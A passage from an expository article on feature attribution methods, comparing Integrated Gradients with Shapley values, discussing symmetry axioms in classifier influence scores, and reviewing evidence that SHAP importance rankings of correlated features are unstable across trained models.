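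The method that stops features early fails this test. If we measure x₂ in a unit three times as large, the input (1, 3) becomes (1, 1) and the scores change from 0.5 and 2.5 to 1.5 each. This is a good reason to reject the method for features such as height and income, whose units are arbitrary, but a weaker one for the pixels of an image, which all share one brightness scale.

The repaired theorem covers methods that use a single path on which no feature reverses direction. The Shapley value with a fixed baseline also preserves symmetry, but it averages over several paths, each changing one feature at a time. Sundararajan and colleagues compare Integrated Gradients with the Shapley value on the model min(x₁, x₂). Suppose this model gives the number of deliveries a firm can make with x₁ drivers and x₂ vans, and the firm has one driver and three vans. With a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients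 gives all the credit to the driver, while the Shapley value gives drivers and vans 1/2 each.

Sundararajan and colleagues call preferring one result to the other "somewhat subjective". The first result suits a manager deciding what to add, since a second driver would allow another delivery and a fourth van would not. The second reflects the fact that the firm could deliver nothing without a van.

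They also claimed that only path methods satisfy efficiency, linearity, a zero score for dummy features and implementation invariance, which requires models with identical outputs to get identical scores. Lundstrom and colleagues point out that the theorem behind this claim comes from research on sharing costs, where costs never fall as demand rises and nobody pays a negative share. Neural networks don't have these restrictions, so the theorem doesn't establish the claim for them.

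A path that reverses direction can give a feature a negative score even when raising that feature never lowers the output. For x₁ × x₂, a path that goes around the square from (0, 0) through (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1) back to (0, 0), then straight to (1, 1), gives scores of −0.5 and 1.5. Lundstrom and colleagues exclude such paths with an extra axiom that no score may be negative if the model never decreases on the way from the baseline to the input. The remaining methods are averages of paths that never reverse direction. Weber's monotonicity axiom similarly excludes negative weights on feature orders.

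### Relabelling a feature's values

A feature's values can also be interchangeable. Datta, Datta and colleagues (2015), in *Influence in Classification via Cooperative Game Theory*, look for global scores that explain how an unknown classifier labelled a set of cases. Their feature symmetry axiom applies anonymity to such data. Their state symmetry axiom requires the scores to stay the same when one feature's values are relabelled, such as by swapping "man" and "woman" throughout the data.

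State symmetry, combined with additivity and a zero score for dummy features, forces every score to zero. Suppose one bank approves only women with jobs and another approves only men with jobs. Swapping the labels "woman" and "man" turns one rule into the other, so by state symmetry sex must have the same score in both. The sum of the two rules approves everyone with a job, so sex is a dummy feature in the sum and scores zero. By additivity, that zero is twice the score of sex in each rule, so sex scores zero in each rule too. Every classifier is a sum of rules that each approve one kind of case, so the same argument applies to all features.

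Local scores avoid this result because each is computed for a particular input and baseline. If the input is a woman with a job and the baseline is a man with a job, sex scores 1 under the first rule and −1 under the second.

Datta and colleagues keep state symmetry but replace additivity with a new axiom. If two datasets have the same approved cases but different rejected ones, a feature's score after pooling the rejected cases must equal the sum of its scores in the two datasets. The same holds when the rejected cases are the same and the approved ones are pooled. Up to a constant factor, the only score that meets their axioms counts how often changing only that feature turns a case in the data into another case with a different outcome.

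If the data contain one case for each combination of sex and employment, both features score 2 for a bank that approves only women with jobs. With the same data, sex scores 0 and employment scores 4 for a bank that approves everyone with a job. In a study of Google's advertising, a feature had the most influence on a Spanish-language advertisement, as one would expect if Google showed it mainly to Spanish speakers.

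State symmetry suits categories such as blood types but fits quantities poorly, because relabelling discards their order and size. A rise in income from $20,000 to $21,000 counts as much as a rise to $200,000 if both change the outcome. The score also requires pairs of cases that differ in only one feature, and real datasets may contain few or none.

*On the influence of dependent features in classification problems* (Davila-Pena, Saavedra-Nieves and Casas-Méndez, 2024) extends the score to features that an analyst has grouped because they depend on one another. For yes-or-no features and outcomes, the extended score becomes the Banzhaf–Owen value, which is calculated by adding a feature only to sets made of whole other groups and any members of its own group.

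Grouping can override the symmetry of a model. Suppose a clinic orders a scan when a patient has at least two of three symptoms, and the analyst groups the first two. The three symptoms are interchangeable in the rule, but the first two score 1/2 each and the third scores 0. The third would change the decision only when added to exactly one of the first two, and the grouping never separates those two.

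### When symmetric data produce an asymmetric model

Training can produce an asymmetric formula from symmetric data. If two blood tests measure almost the same thing, a model may rely mainly on one of them, and the symmetry axioms then don't apply to that model. *The Attribution Impossibility* proves that no global score, such as the average absolute SHAP value, can give a faithful, stable and complete ranking of such features.

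The theorem assumes only the Rashomon property, meaning that for any two features in the same correlated group, the first scores higher in one model and the second scores higher in another.

Suppose swapping two features leaves the distribution of the data unchanged, but a model gives them different scores. Swapping the features in the model's formula gives a second model with the same expected error and the two scores reversed. If the training method has no built-in preference between the features and never produces exact ties, each feature has a probability of 1/2 of scoring higher. Any fixed ranking of the two then disagrees with half the models, and two separately trained models disagree with each other half the time.

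This argument doesn't use correlation, although the paper lists zero correlation as a way to escape the theorem. Two independent features with equal effects also have mirror-image models, and chance variation in the training data can decide which one scores higher. Correlation matters because it lets features with unequal effects change order too. In simulations, features whose effects differed by 0.5 never changed order at a correlation of 0.5, but did so 44% of the time at a correlation of 0.95. The exact threshold is uncertain because, at a correlation of 0.9 and a difference of 0.2, the reversal rate is 48% in one of the paper's tables and zero in another.

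How unequal the scores become within one model depends on how it was trained. Lasso can give a near-duplicate a score of zero, while random forests train their trees independently, so near-duplicates get similar scores. For boosted trees, the paper's basic formula predicts that at a correlation of 0.9 the favoured feature will appear in 5.3 times as many splits as the other. The measured ratio was 2.0 for trees with one split and 1.3 for trees three levels deep, so the formula overstates the imbalance, but the impossibility theorem doesn't depend on the formula.

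### How often rankings change

The most detailed experiments use breast cancer data with 30 features, which form 435 pairs. The table counts pairs whose order reversed more than 10% of the time.

| What varied | Unstable pairs |
|---|---|
| 50 boosted-tree models, each scored on different test cases | 162 |
| 50 boosted-tree models, all scored on the same test cases | 102 |
| 20 neural networks | 380 |
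| One neural network, with SHAP recomputed using new reference cases | 47 |

The second row is better evidence than the first, because changing the test cases can itself change the scores. The last row shows that errors in estimating SHAP explain only a small part of the instability in neural networks. Across boosted-tree models, the order of importance of two tumour-cell measurements with a correlation of 0.98, worst perimeter and worst area, reversed 48% of the time. The order of another pair, with a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, reversed only 2% of the time.

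In the survey of 77 public datasets, 71 had at least one pair of features with a correlation above 0.5. The survey counted 68% of the datasets as unstable, meaning that at least one such pair reversed order in more than 10% of 20 models. The rate was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for those with more. Datasets with more features have more pairs, and one unstable pair was enough for a dataset to count as unstable. The paper's introduction describes the result as a change in the most important feature, which the survey did not measure.

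Correlated features can still have a stable ranking. In 32,581 loans from Lending Club, three pairs of features had correlations of about 0.5 to 0.86, but the ranking within each pair was stable because one feature was clearly more important.

Instability can have serious consequences when a lender must explain a refusal. In a simulation with five related kinds of income, including salary and bonus, the main reason given to 43% of 6,602 rejected applicants depended on which of 25 models the lender used.

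### Ties and averages

Averaging over models restores the missing symmetry. If one model outputs x and its mirror image outputs y, their average is (x + y)/2, which is symmetric. Averages over a limited number of models are rarely exactly equal, so the analyst needs a rule for declaring a tie. The paper suggests reporting a tie when the average difference between two scores is less than 1.96 times its standard error.

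Conditional expectations can also produce ties, as they did for the exact copies in the bank example. The paper argues that conditional expectations don't help with near-duplicates that have equal effects and the same causal position. Its experiments can't confirm this because they used an interventional version of SHAP, which the paper acknowledges does not implement conditional scores exactly.

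The paper's figure of less than 1% reversals with 25 models comes from one simulation, and another found 3% to 4%. For the perimeter and area of the tumour cells, averages over 25 models still reversed 30% of the time. The rate fell to zero with 50 models, but the experiment had only 50 in total, so there was no second set to compare with the first. The paper's formula requires about 120 models.
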